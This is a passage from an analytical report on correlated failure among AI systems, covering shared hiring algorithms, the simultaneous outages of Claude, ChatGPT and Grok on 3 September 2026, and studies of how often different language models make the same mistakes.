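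The result comes from averaging, which with 25 firms cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. But the reduction is this large only because the simulated errors are independent, an assumption that Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible. If the errors of any two assessments had a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 of them would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.36. They also concede that combining assessments may not be feasible. Reproducing every hiring manager's judgement would require asking all of them, which would leave little reason to use the algorithm.

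### What a shared system fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it explores too little. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and never discover that those recruiters were wrong.

In one model, people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates. Each newcomer picks the option with the better record so far, so a run of early bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option for good. Everyone sees the same record under monoculture, while separate groups keep their own under polyculture.

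Suppose a society that keeps a single shared record has a 20% chance of settling on the worse of two options and never learning which is better. If three groups start from the same data but keep separate records, each with the same 20% chance, all three settle on the worse option only 0.8% of the time. If even one group stays with the better option, an observer who pools the records will eventually identify it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely to fail than separate groups are.

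Hiring forces some exploration, because firms that cannot get their first-choice candidate must try someone else. Firms using separate algorithms still did better than firms sharing one in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, as long as the shared algorithm itself was no better than the separate ones. A combined system lost less value than either arrangement and learned about as much as the separate algorithms did.

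They qualify the concession by noting that large platforms such as Google and Netflix already experiment deliberately, and that not everyone follows recommendations. A small minority who ignore the shared algorithm, or who enjoy taking risks, can give everyone else the missing information. Uneven adoption would help in the same way, because people who work differently find out whether the alternatives are any good.

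### Repairing, improving and replacing a shared system

Hedden and Raghavan also see a practical advantage in having only one algorithm. If it discriminates, its ranking leads directly to the outcome, so the fault may be easier to find and remove. Under polyculture, the outcome depends on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire. Bone and colleagues are less hopeful about detection. They argue that an individual firm can hardly see a market-wide bias, and that regulators should run standard audits to compare firms. The two views are compatible if someone is responsible for looking at the whole market, since a single employer doesn't know that others rejected the same people.

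A fault is simpler to repair if one provider is responsible for it, because one correction can reach every user. But a bad correction can spread just as quickly, as the faulty security update of 2024 did.

Better models should also make fewer mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. The researchers used 20 language models to rank real CVs for real job descriptions, then simulated the resulting hiring. By the researchers' own ratings of the applicants, firms hired best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms hired worst when all shared one randomly chosen model. The recent models agreed with one another more than randomly selected models did, but their accuracy more than offset this.

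The results of the same experiment depend heavily on which outcome one counts. When each of 20 firms used a different model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, it would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But when Kim and colleagues gave each firm exactly one job to fill, the applicants who found work under a single shared model got firms they liked better, as Peng and Garg had predicted. An applicant acceptable to one firm was acceptable to all, so they could choose among them.

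Firms might also protect themselves by switching providers. The AI officers in IBM's survey who said they could quickly pause or redirect their systems come close to making this argument. The argument is persuasive when one firm has a problem with its provider. But if one of four equally large providers fails and all its customers switch at once, each of the other three needs enough spare capacity for a third more work.

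### Why the fixed number of jobs matters

Hedden and Raghavan expect their results for hiring to extend to lending and college admissions, since lenders have limited money to lend and colleges have limited places. Film awards are different because every jury can choose the same actor. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

The reply about exclusion does not carry over to outages, which are more like film awards than hiring. When a bad ranking costs one candidate a job, another candidate gets it, so the number of people without a job is the same in every outcome. But when one hospital's software stops, nothing guarantees that a second hospital's software will keep running. Sharing a system can therefore leave the average number of outages unchanged and still make all the failures happen at once, as with the insurer's 1,000 clients.

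The bound of two doesn't apply to outages either. In that model, every source always produces a ranking and every firm always hires someone, so the model doesn't cover a system that stops working. The incentive behind the bound still exists, but it is weaker. Suppose nine of ten equal shops share a system that fails and closes them for one day every three years. If the tenth had the stock and staff to serve ten times its usual number of customers that day, it would gain nine days' extra sales, which is less than 1% of its sales over the three years. Better information about candidates, by contrast, helps a firm every time it hires.

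One defence of monoculture is that separate recruiters and algorithms make similar mistakes, so the alternative is less diverse than it looks. This weakens the sceptics' case that competition limits the danger. If AI models also make similar mistakes, a firm that switches providers may find the same flaw in the new model.

A system that combines several AI models can outvote one bad model, but whether it keeps running depends on how many of them it needs. If it needs answers from ten models, each available 99% of the time and failing independently, it will work only about 90% of the time. If it needs an answer from only one of the ten, losing a model hardly matters, though every user still depends on the service that combines them.

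The argument about repair applies better here. Recovery time determines whether two failures overlap, so a fault that one provider can fix for everyone in a day is much less dangerous than one that each user has to fix separately. Central repair helps only if the provider can correct the model and its customers can safely go back to using it.

The argument from uneven adoption applies most directly here, because a fault cannot stop work that does not depend on the faulty system. Many firms in the Greek survey are still only experimenting with AI, and such firms limit how much of the economy one fault could stop, as long as their suppliers can keep working too.

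## Do rival AI services stop working at the same time?

Switching to another provider helps only if the other provider is still running. On the morning of 3 September 2026, the rival American services Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Grok (xAI, owned by SpaceX) all had outages at the same time. Outages at each of them are common, but Walker (2026) pointed out that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down together.

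### The morning of 3 September 2026

Most of the timeline comes from the companies' own status pages and statements, which WIRED collected. All times are Pacific.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:05 am | An outage at the Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 7:43 am | 8:17 or 9:55 am | A routing error |

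OpenAI's outage has two end times. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI told WIRED it had a fix in place by about 8:17, but that its status page later showed a second period of errors. Pulsetic's copy of the status record, *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), shows the incident open until 9:55. All three services therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, and perhaps for as long as an hour and a half.

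The start times for Claude and Grok are when Anthropic and xAI posted notices, and the faults may have begun earlier. OpenAI posted its first notice at 7:58, 15 minutes after the time it later gave for the routing error. The seven minutes between Anthropic's and xAI's notices therefore don't show which service failed first.

Claude and ChatGPT failed only in part. Anthropic reported errors on some of its models, and OpenAI said that some users could not access ChatGPT. The coding tool Cursor also had problems, even though it runs on models from more than one provider, and it blamed Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

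The services may have shared a component, users who left one may have overloaded another, or the timing may have been a coincidence. The explanation may differ among the three services.

### A data centre shared by rivals

There is fairly good evidence that Claude and Grok depend on a shared component. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. After the September outage, SpaceX apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is one of those partners, and it reported trouble within minutes of xAI. Its spokesperson blamed infrastructure in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *All the major AI chatbots are experiencing outages right now*.

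This evidence is still circumstantial. No company had linked the incidents when eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* compared their records, and Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, according to *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (2026), so the apology may have been meant for Google. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, and a fault inside that building should not have stopped Grok. Unless Grok still relied on Colossus 1 in some way, a fault that stopped both services would have had to affect something that several SpaceX sites share, such as a power supply or a network link.

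An outage in Memphis would at least explain why Claude only partly failed. Anthropic also gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site would only reduce its capacity. A software fault that affected only certain models would look much the same from outside.

SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a competitor, because engineering problems had made the site more useful to rent out than to keep for its own use. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that SpaceX had planned to train its best models on three campuses working as one, but data took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and the other two. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* adds that the site had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations.

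A firm that chose Grok as its backup for Claude in April 2026 would have had contracts with two rival companies. A month later, both services may have depended on equipment in Memphis, although neither contract had changed. The firm could have learned about the deal from the news, but not which Claude models would run there or what the site shared with the machines behind Grok.

Evidence that ChatGPT shared a component with the other two is much weaker. People first suspected cloud and network companies, but ITPro found that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, said its services were running normally. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* mentions problems at Azure in the same period, but nobody has confirmed a connection.

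### Failures with a known common cause

Cloud and network companies were obvious suspects because their failures had disrupted AI services before. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS emptied the address record that programs use to find DynamoDB, one of its main databases, in its Northern Virginia region. Those programs could no longer reach the database, and AWS took more than fourteen hours to recover fully. Nine days later, Azure had a failure in Front Door, which directs web traffic to customers' applications. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the network-testing company Ookla cites both incidents as cases where trouble in a cloud's management systems quickly became visible to AI users.

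Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is a more direct example of rivals failing together. An internal configuration file grew too large for the software that read it, and the software crashed across Cloudflare's network. Many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude that morning, although there was nothing wrong with the models. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

An AI service can also fail because of a fault at a supplier that its customers have never heard of. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers had errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) attributed this to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service recovered after three and a half hours, but the infrastructure provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network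 with requests, then disrupted the network again.

AI companies with no supplier in common can still have outages at the same time if their data centres are near each other. Texas and Virginia together have more than 40% of current and planned data centre capacity in the United States, according to Swiss Re's *More correlated and concentrated insurance risks*. Both states are exposed to floods, hail and high winds, and data centres that are close together may also share a power grid and telecommunications lines. A single event in these states would probably affect much less than 40% of US capacity. A hailstorm may damage one campus and miss another fifty miles away, though a grid failure could reach a whole region. Physical damage matters more for how long an outage lasts than for how many services it stops. Engineers can correct a configuration file in hours, but a modern campus can cost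 about $50 billion to replace, and Swiss Re warns of long waits for specialised equipment.

### Users who move to a rival

The overload explanation for ChatGPT's outage began as speculation on the social network X. According to this theory, Claude and Grok users moved to ChatGPT when those services went down, and the extra load brought it down too. The timing fits, since OpenAI's routing error began 80 minutes after Anthropic's first notice. But OpenAI told WIRED about a routing error and did not mention a surge. A surge might conceivably have triggered the error, but we can't tell from the timing whether it did.

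Losing part of a service can overload the rest. OpenAI described an incident in which a regional copy of a database became unavailable during cloud maintenance. The remaining copies could not handle the full workload, so requests slowed down or failed. This made the system's caches, which store recent answers so that the database does not have to produce them again, less effective, which increased the load further. Engineers ended the incident by sending traffic away from the affected region. A rival company's service could be overloaded in a similar way if enough customers of a failed service switched to it.

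The clearest hint that an outage at one AI service has overloaded another comes from 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity were all down on the same morning. ChatGPT had failed overnight and failed again later in the morning. Perplexity's site displayed a message that it was over capacity because of a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Claude's error was instead a problem displaying the page. ChatGPT's site also displayed an at-capacity message, so a message of this kind doesn't prove that the extra visitors came from a rival.

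The relative size of the services also matters, because overload is most likely when users leave a large service for a small one. Suppose that a large service handles 100 requests a second and a small one handles 10. If the large one fails and a fifth of its requests go to the small one, the small one's load triples. If the small one fails and all its requests go to the large one, the large one's load rises by only 10%. Users may have moved from a large service to a small one in June 2024. On 3 September 2026 they would have been moving towards ChatGPT, which has long been the most popular of the three. Claude has grown a great deal, which has narrowed the gap, but its users still seem less likely to overload ChatGPT than the reverse.

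Overload may become more common as firms set up their software to switch providers automatically. A person who finds Claude down may wait, but a program will send its next request to the backup within a second, and so will every other program with the same settings. Figures on how many users switch are scarce. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* reports that activity rose on Claude, Gemini and Copilot during an OpenAI outage in June 2026, but gives no figures.

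### Coincidence

It is easy to underestimate how often outages at rival services could overlap by chance, because these services have many incidents. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History* (2026) lists incidents at Claude on 5, 13 and 24 August 2026. Including the one on 3 September, Claude had at least four incidents in thirty days, lasting between an hour and a half and seven hours. OpenAI had another incident on 4 September, which affected users in Asia and the Pacific, and The National CIO Review counted the 3 September outage as ChatGPT's second that week.

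A rough calculation shows how often incidents at rival services would overlap by chance. Suppose that each of three services has four incidents a month, that each incident lasts three hours, and that all are independent. Each service is then disrupted for 12 of the 720 hours in a month, or 1/60 of the time, so an incident at one service has a 1/60 chance of starting while a particular rival is already disrupted. Any two services have eight incidents a month between them, so their incidents would overlap about once every seven and a half months.

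For incidents at all three services to overlap, one has to begin while the other two services are already having incidents. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 1/60 × 1/60, or 1/3,600. With twelve incidents a month across the three services, a triple overlap would happen by chance once in 300 months, or 25 years.

If Claude and Grok failed from one cause, however, only OpenAI's timing needs to be a coincidence. An unrelated three-hour incident at OpenAI would overlap with a given three-hour outage elsewhere if it began up to three hours before or after that outage. With four such incidents in a 720-hour month, the chance of an overlap is about 4 × 6/720, or one in thirty. That is unlikely but not astonishing, and the chance would be higher in a week when OpenAI was having more trouble than usual. OpenAI has also broken its own routing before, and in another incident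 it made a configuration change that an internal service could not handle, which left users unable to log in.

The most plausible account of 3 September is therefore that an outage in Memphis stopped Grok and part of Claude, and that ChatGPT failed separately. The claim about Memphis is based on circumstantial evidence, and the claim about ChatGPT is based on OpenAI's brief explanation and the arithmetic above.

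Earlier overlaps do not show a hidden common cause either. Besides the June 2024 overlap, ChatGPT and Claude had trouble on the same day in March 2025 (TechRadar, 2025) and on 20 April 2026 (LADbible, *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage*, 2026). With the Cloudflare outage and 3 September, that makes at least five overlaps in 27 months, one of them with a known common cause. By the calculation above, chance alone would produce three or four. The comparison is crude, because the press notices only the larger outages and the rate of incidents has changed since 2024.

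### What user reports measure

The most widely quoted figures on AI outages come from Ookla. It analysed 3.72 million problem reports that American users sent to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. For each service, it counted the days on which reports exceeded ten times that service's median for the whole period. The combined count for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

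Part of the rise reflects Claude's growth. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 of the 471 days in the sample. Since 235 days fall below the median, only about 40 of the days after mid-July can have been quieter than the median. Ookla was in effect comparing Claude's worst days in 2026 with a quiet day soon after people began using it in large numbers. As the number of users grows, even a modest fault can produce ten times as many reports as that quiet day had. Ookla describes Claude as an example of the volatility that comes with rapid growth. The rise was much smaller for the other three services, which together had 12 days of heavy disruption in early 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier.

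ChatGPT shows the opposite effect. It had four of the five largest days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. But its median is so high that only a very large outage exceeds ten times the median.

Even a perfect count of this kind would not measure how often services fail together. The totals would be the same whether the 51 disruptions all fell on different days of the 90-day first quarter, or all 12 disruptions at the other three services fell on days when Claude was also disrupted, including two days when all four were. Two services can also fail on the same day without overlapping, if one recovers at noon and the other fails at four.

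User reports are also a poor guide to which services have failed. On 3 September, Downdetector received a burst of reports about Gemini, but Google never confirmed a general outage. Trackers' counts also differ widely. Downdetector had more than 37,000 ChatGPT reports at around 8 am Pacific time, while Pulsetic's count for the same incident peaked at 11 an hour. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026) records a peak of 185 an hour for Claude that day, so someone relying on Pulsetic alone would have thought Claude's trouble far worse than ChatGPT's.

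Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that businesses take on both the cloud's risks and the AI provider's own. Ookla's data do support this more limited point. If the cloud works 99.9% of the time, the provider's own systems work 99.5% of the time, and the two fail independently, a customer gets a working service about 99.4% of the time. A second provider on the same cloud protects the customer when the first provider's own systems fail (0.5% of the time), but not when the cloud fails (0.1%).

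### How long the outages lasted, and what companies could disclose

All these outages were short. Grok was down for about three and a half hours on 3 September, OpenAI's problems in July lasted nearly seven hours, and even AWS recovered within a day. When repairs are this quick, separate causes seldom produce a joint failure that matters. Most of the work for which the Greek firms in Kantar's survey used AI could have waited a few hours. The providers' own engineers repaired the faults, so nobody needed help from an industry that uses no AI. The outages show that rival services can stop together, but not whether an economy could manage without those services for months, as it might have to if a provider or a government withdrew a model.

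Overlapping failures offer an easy way to find out what the services share, if companies publish enough about them. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that when the cause of such failures is unclear, firms cannot judge how concentrated their dependence is or how likely a repeat is. Customers typically learn only that there were "elevated errors" and when they ended.

The three explanations would leave different traces. If a shared component failed, both services should have lost the same site, cloud region or network link within seconds of each other. If displaced users overloaded a service, its traffic should have climbed before the fault appeared. If the failures coincided by chance, engineers should find neither pattern. Providers could help distinguish these cases by publishing when the fault itself began, where it was, which supplier was involved and how much traffic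 they had in the preceding hour. For 3 September, SpaceX could largely answer the question by naming the partners it apologised to and saying what failed in Memphis. OpenAI has since marked its record of the incident "Write-up published", and that write-up is the first place to check the overload theory.

Incident reports, however, come only after something has broken, and a firm choosing a backup needs to know beforehand which data centres and network suppliers each service could not run without. Providers may not want to publish a list that would also help attackers and competitors, but they could give it to customers in confidence. The firm with Claude and Grok could then have asked in May whether its backup would still work if the Memphis data centre went down.

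## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A backup AI service can stay up through an outage and still give the same wrong answer as the service it replaces. If models M and N both accept a certain kind of forged document as genuine, a bank that switches from M to N is no safer from that kind of forgery.

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was comparing two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was doing the same for signals around Gothenburg. The method relies on the programmers making different mistakes.

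### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students worked separately, all from the same specification, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

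Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, and on some inputs eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, meaning coincidences this frequent would occur less than 1% of the time if the versions failed independently.

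A few years later, Knight and Leveson reported average failure rates from their experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A single version failed in about 700 cases per million. If failures had been independent, at least two of three versions would have failed together in no more than about 1.5 cases per million (3 × 0.0007²). The actual average was about 40. A majority vote among three versions therefore failed about one-seventeenth as often as a single version, but about 27 times as often as it would have if failures were independent.

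Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. But many of the joint failures came from faults in quite different parts of the programs that happened to cause failures on the same inputs.

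The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of the method, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers and a casual process, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software that lives depend on. In a UCLA experiment with six versions, the programmers had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

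Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults misses the point, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA experiment had not tested for independence, and that their own versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They were defending their own work, so their best argument is that a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, ran the same analysis on 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion. A stricter process might still reduce joint failures, but nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment.

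In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with AI models as programmers. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded any program that failed three basic tests, then checked which of the remaining tests each program failed. For a typical problem, 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. For extreme inputs, such as the largest ones allowed, the figure was 72%. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

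### How alike two models' errors are

Two models can get the same question wrong but choose different wrong answers. Kim and colleagues measured how often the wrong answers match, using multiple-choice results for 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong. Among the 71 models, whose questions each had three wrong options, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. Among the 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

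Random guessing is a weak baseline because good multiple-choice questions have tempting wrong options. Even two students who had never met would pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, with 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to pick each wrong option. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than these estimates predicted. The comparison doesn't account for differences in question difficulty, which may explain part of the remaining overlap.

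Some AI products are almost identical without any public sign of it. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. A firm that kept one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against wrong answers, and would not have learned this from its contracts.

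Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, most models weaker than the marker got higher scores than they deserved, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the marker's. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

Most firms with a backup model want to know how often it will be right when the main model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average error correlations between pairs of models, on a scale where 0 means one model's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 means both are wrong on exactly the same questions. The averages were 0.53 in mathematics, 0.27 in programming and 0.25 in multiple-choice science. If a main model and its backup were each wrong on 10% of questions and their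 errors were independent, the backup would be wrong on 10% of the questions the main model got wrong. With a correlation of 0.53, it would be wrong on 58% of them, and with 0.25, on about a third. The backup would still correct many of the main model's mistakes, but far fewer than its 90% accuracy suggests.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports even higher correlations between models' forecasting errors. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, estimated the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some random variation.

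These correlations are hard to interpret because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters who know nothing each toss their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are independent, because both are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not by itself evidence of shared reasoning, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

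Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Organisations that relied on different models would therefore have made plans with the same bias. The models, which include GPT-4o, are old, and their training data may have included the outcomes of about a quarter of the questions, though leaving those questions out hardly changed the correlations. The human crowd on Metaculus was much more accurate than any of the models. Spiro found no clear sign that the crowd's forecasts had begun to follow the models' forecasts, although the test could easily have missed a small effect.

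### Why pairs do not show how often everyone is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often every available model gets the same question wrong. Chen calls the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong "beta". "All-wrong rate" is a clearer name, because the beta factor in reliability engineering is a different measure.

Suppose that three models answer 100 questions. Each is wrong on 20, and any two of them are both wrong on 10. The error correlation of every pair is then

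(0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375.

At least two patterns of mistakes fit these facts.

| Number of models wrong | Questions in pattern A | Questions in pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 0 |
| None | 60 | 70 |

In pattern A, every pair of models gets the same ten questions wrong, so the all-wrong rate is 10%. In pattern B, each pair gets a different ten questions wrong, and the third model always gets them right, so the all-wrong rate is zero. The models' accuracy and pairwise correlations are the same in A and B, so these measurements alone can't distinguish the two patterns. Chen uses an old result in probability to prove that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models. The only way to find the all-wrong rate is to give all the models the same questions and count how many they all get wrong.

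The difference grows with the number of models if there are a few questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose every model is wrong on the same 5% of questions, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong on any other question. One model is then wrong on 24% of all questions, two are both wrong on 8.8%, and five are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%, just as adding pumps cannot remove the risk that the beta factor describes.

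### Seventeen questions

Chen gave 330 open-ended mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers, from leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small, cheap ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, an all-wrong rate of 0.052. The best model was wrong on about 54 questions, so none of the other 66 models could have corrected nearly a third of its mistakes. At least one model answered the rest correctly, but a user would not have known which model to believe. Most firms choose from only two or three models, and any smaller selection of the 67 would have an all-wrong rate at least as high on these questions.

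A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of AI models predicts that every AI model will get the same question wrong at a rate of 0.021, or about seven questions. A more detailed calculation that uses a separate correlation for each pair predicts 0.023. The actual rate was more than twice either prediction, as one would expect if some questions are too hard for every AI model.

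The count of 17 is small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 0.030 to 0.081, and Chen puts the ratio of the actual to the predicted rate between 1.7 and 3.4, with 90% confidence. The prediction also depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used a different kind of correlation, which gave a prediction of 0.0016 and made the actual rate look 32 times the predicted rate. Chen acknowledges and explains the error, but the paper has only one author, so someone else should repeat the calculation, although the count of 17 does not depend on it.

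The count depends on the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the question looks like a joint failure. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found examples in another test, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 models were marked wrong on 160 of them. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions had either a wrong key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and on most of the 160 questions the models' answers were more varied.

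A few mistakes of this kind could change Chen's result. If ten of the 17 questions had faulty keys, seven real failures would remain, roughly the number that the correlations predict. A few mathematicians could check all 17 answers in a day or so. Bradley's examples suggest starting with the questions that nearly all the models answered the same way, since a problem that is merely too hard should produce a variety of wrong answers.

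Chen also found joint failures on other tests. On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all 67 models got the same 13 wrong. On a programming test, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems. The programming grader runs the code instead of comparing it with a written answer, so faulty answer keys are less likely to explain the whole pattern, although a faulty test case could have the same effect.

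Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, because with dozens of models and only a few options, one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers. On 10 of the 79, every model was wrong. Five language models graded the written answers, so this count is less certain than the one in mathematics. But the written test is closer to the work firms give to AI, since a discharge letter or a loan assessment has no list of options.

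### When many AI systems act at once

Many decisions combine in a market, so mistakes in the same direction add up instead of cancelling out. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models' mistakes would cancel out. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and recorded how much each model chose to buy or sell. They then subtracted the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left.

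If N models have leftovers with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows but the second does not, so the second term is a floor on the risk. Ross and colleagues measured a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, which puts ρ a little under 0.5.

| Number of models | Variance of the average, as measured | Variance if models were independent |
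|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0128 | 0.0053 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Adding models can remove only about half of the variance in the combined leftover, and the first eight models remove most of that half. The leftover's typical size, measured by its standard deviation, falls by only about 30%. The leftover includes any response to recent price trends or analysts' opinions, and some of those responses may be sensible rather than mistaken. The variance that remains however many models are added is therefore evidence that the models act alike, but it doesn't measure how often they are all wrong.

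Ross and colleagues also simulated a market to find out when acting alike does harm. A single asset had a true value of 100, which jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. AI traders received a noisy estimate of it and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, which suggests that acting alike helps in a market where everyone reads accurate information the same way.

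The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to every round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling the traders to act on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, many AI traders concluded that the asset was overpriced and sold. The pricing error now rose with the number of AI traders. When all the traders were AI, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of only noise traders. Every AI order had pushed the price towards the true value under ordinary mixed commentary, but the share that did so fell to 68% for one model, 54% for another and 42% for the third under the false commentary.

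This illustrates how a shared input can act as a coupling factor, but it does not show that sharing a *model* caused the damage. Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so there was no mixed market for comparison, and a mixture reading the same commentary might have done just as badly. The experiment also does not show that people would have done better. The noise traders could not be misled because they read nothing, but human traders who read eight unanimous reports might well have sold too. Real markets also have many assets, as well as participants who can profit by correcting an error.

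### Why models resemble one another

Ross and colleagues favour capability, rather than a shared provider, as the main reason models resemble each other. Among their 21 pairs of models, more capable pairs behaved more alike, while having the same provider made no significant difference. If this explanation is right, two leading models from rival companies may have more errors in common than two mediocre models from one company, so buying from two companies may protect a firm less than it would if resemblance came mainly from sharing a provider.

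Chen finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same provider, as do Kim and colleagues. In Chen's smaller set of 15 models, the average error correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the gap was smaller, at 0.40 against 0.38. In Kim and colleagues' data, being from the same company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one.

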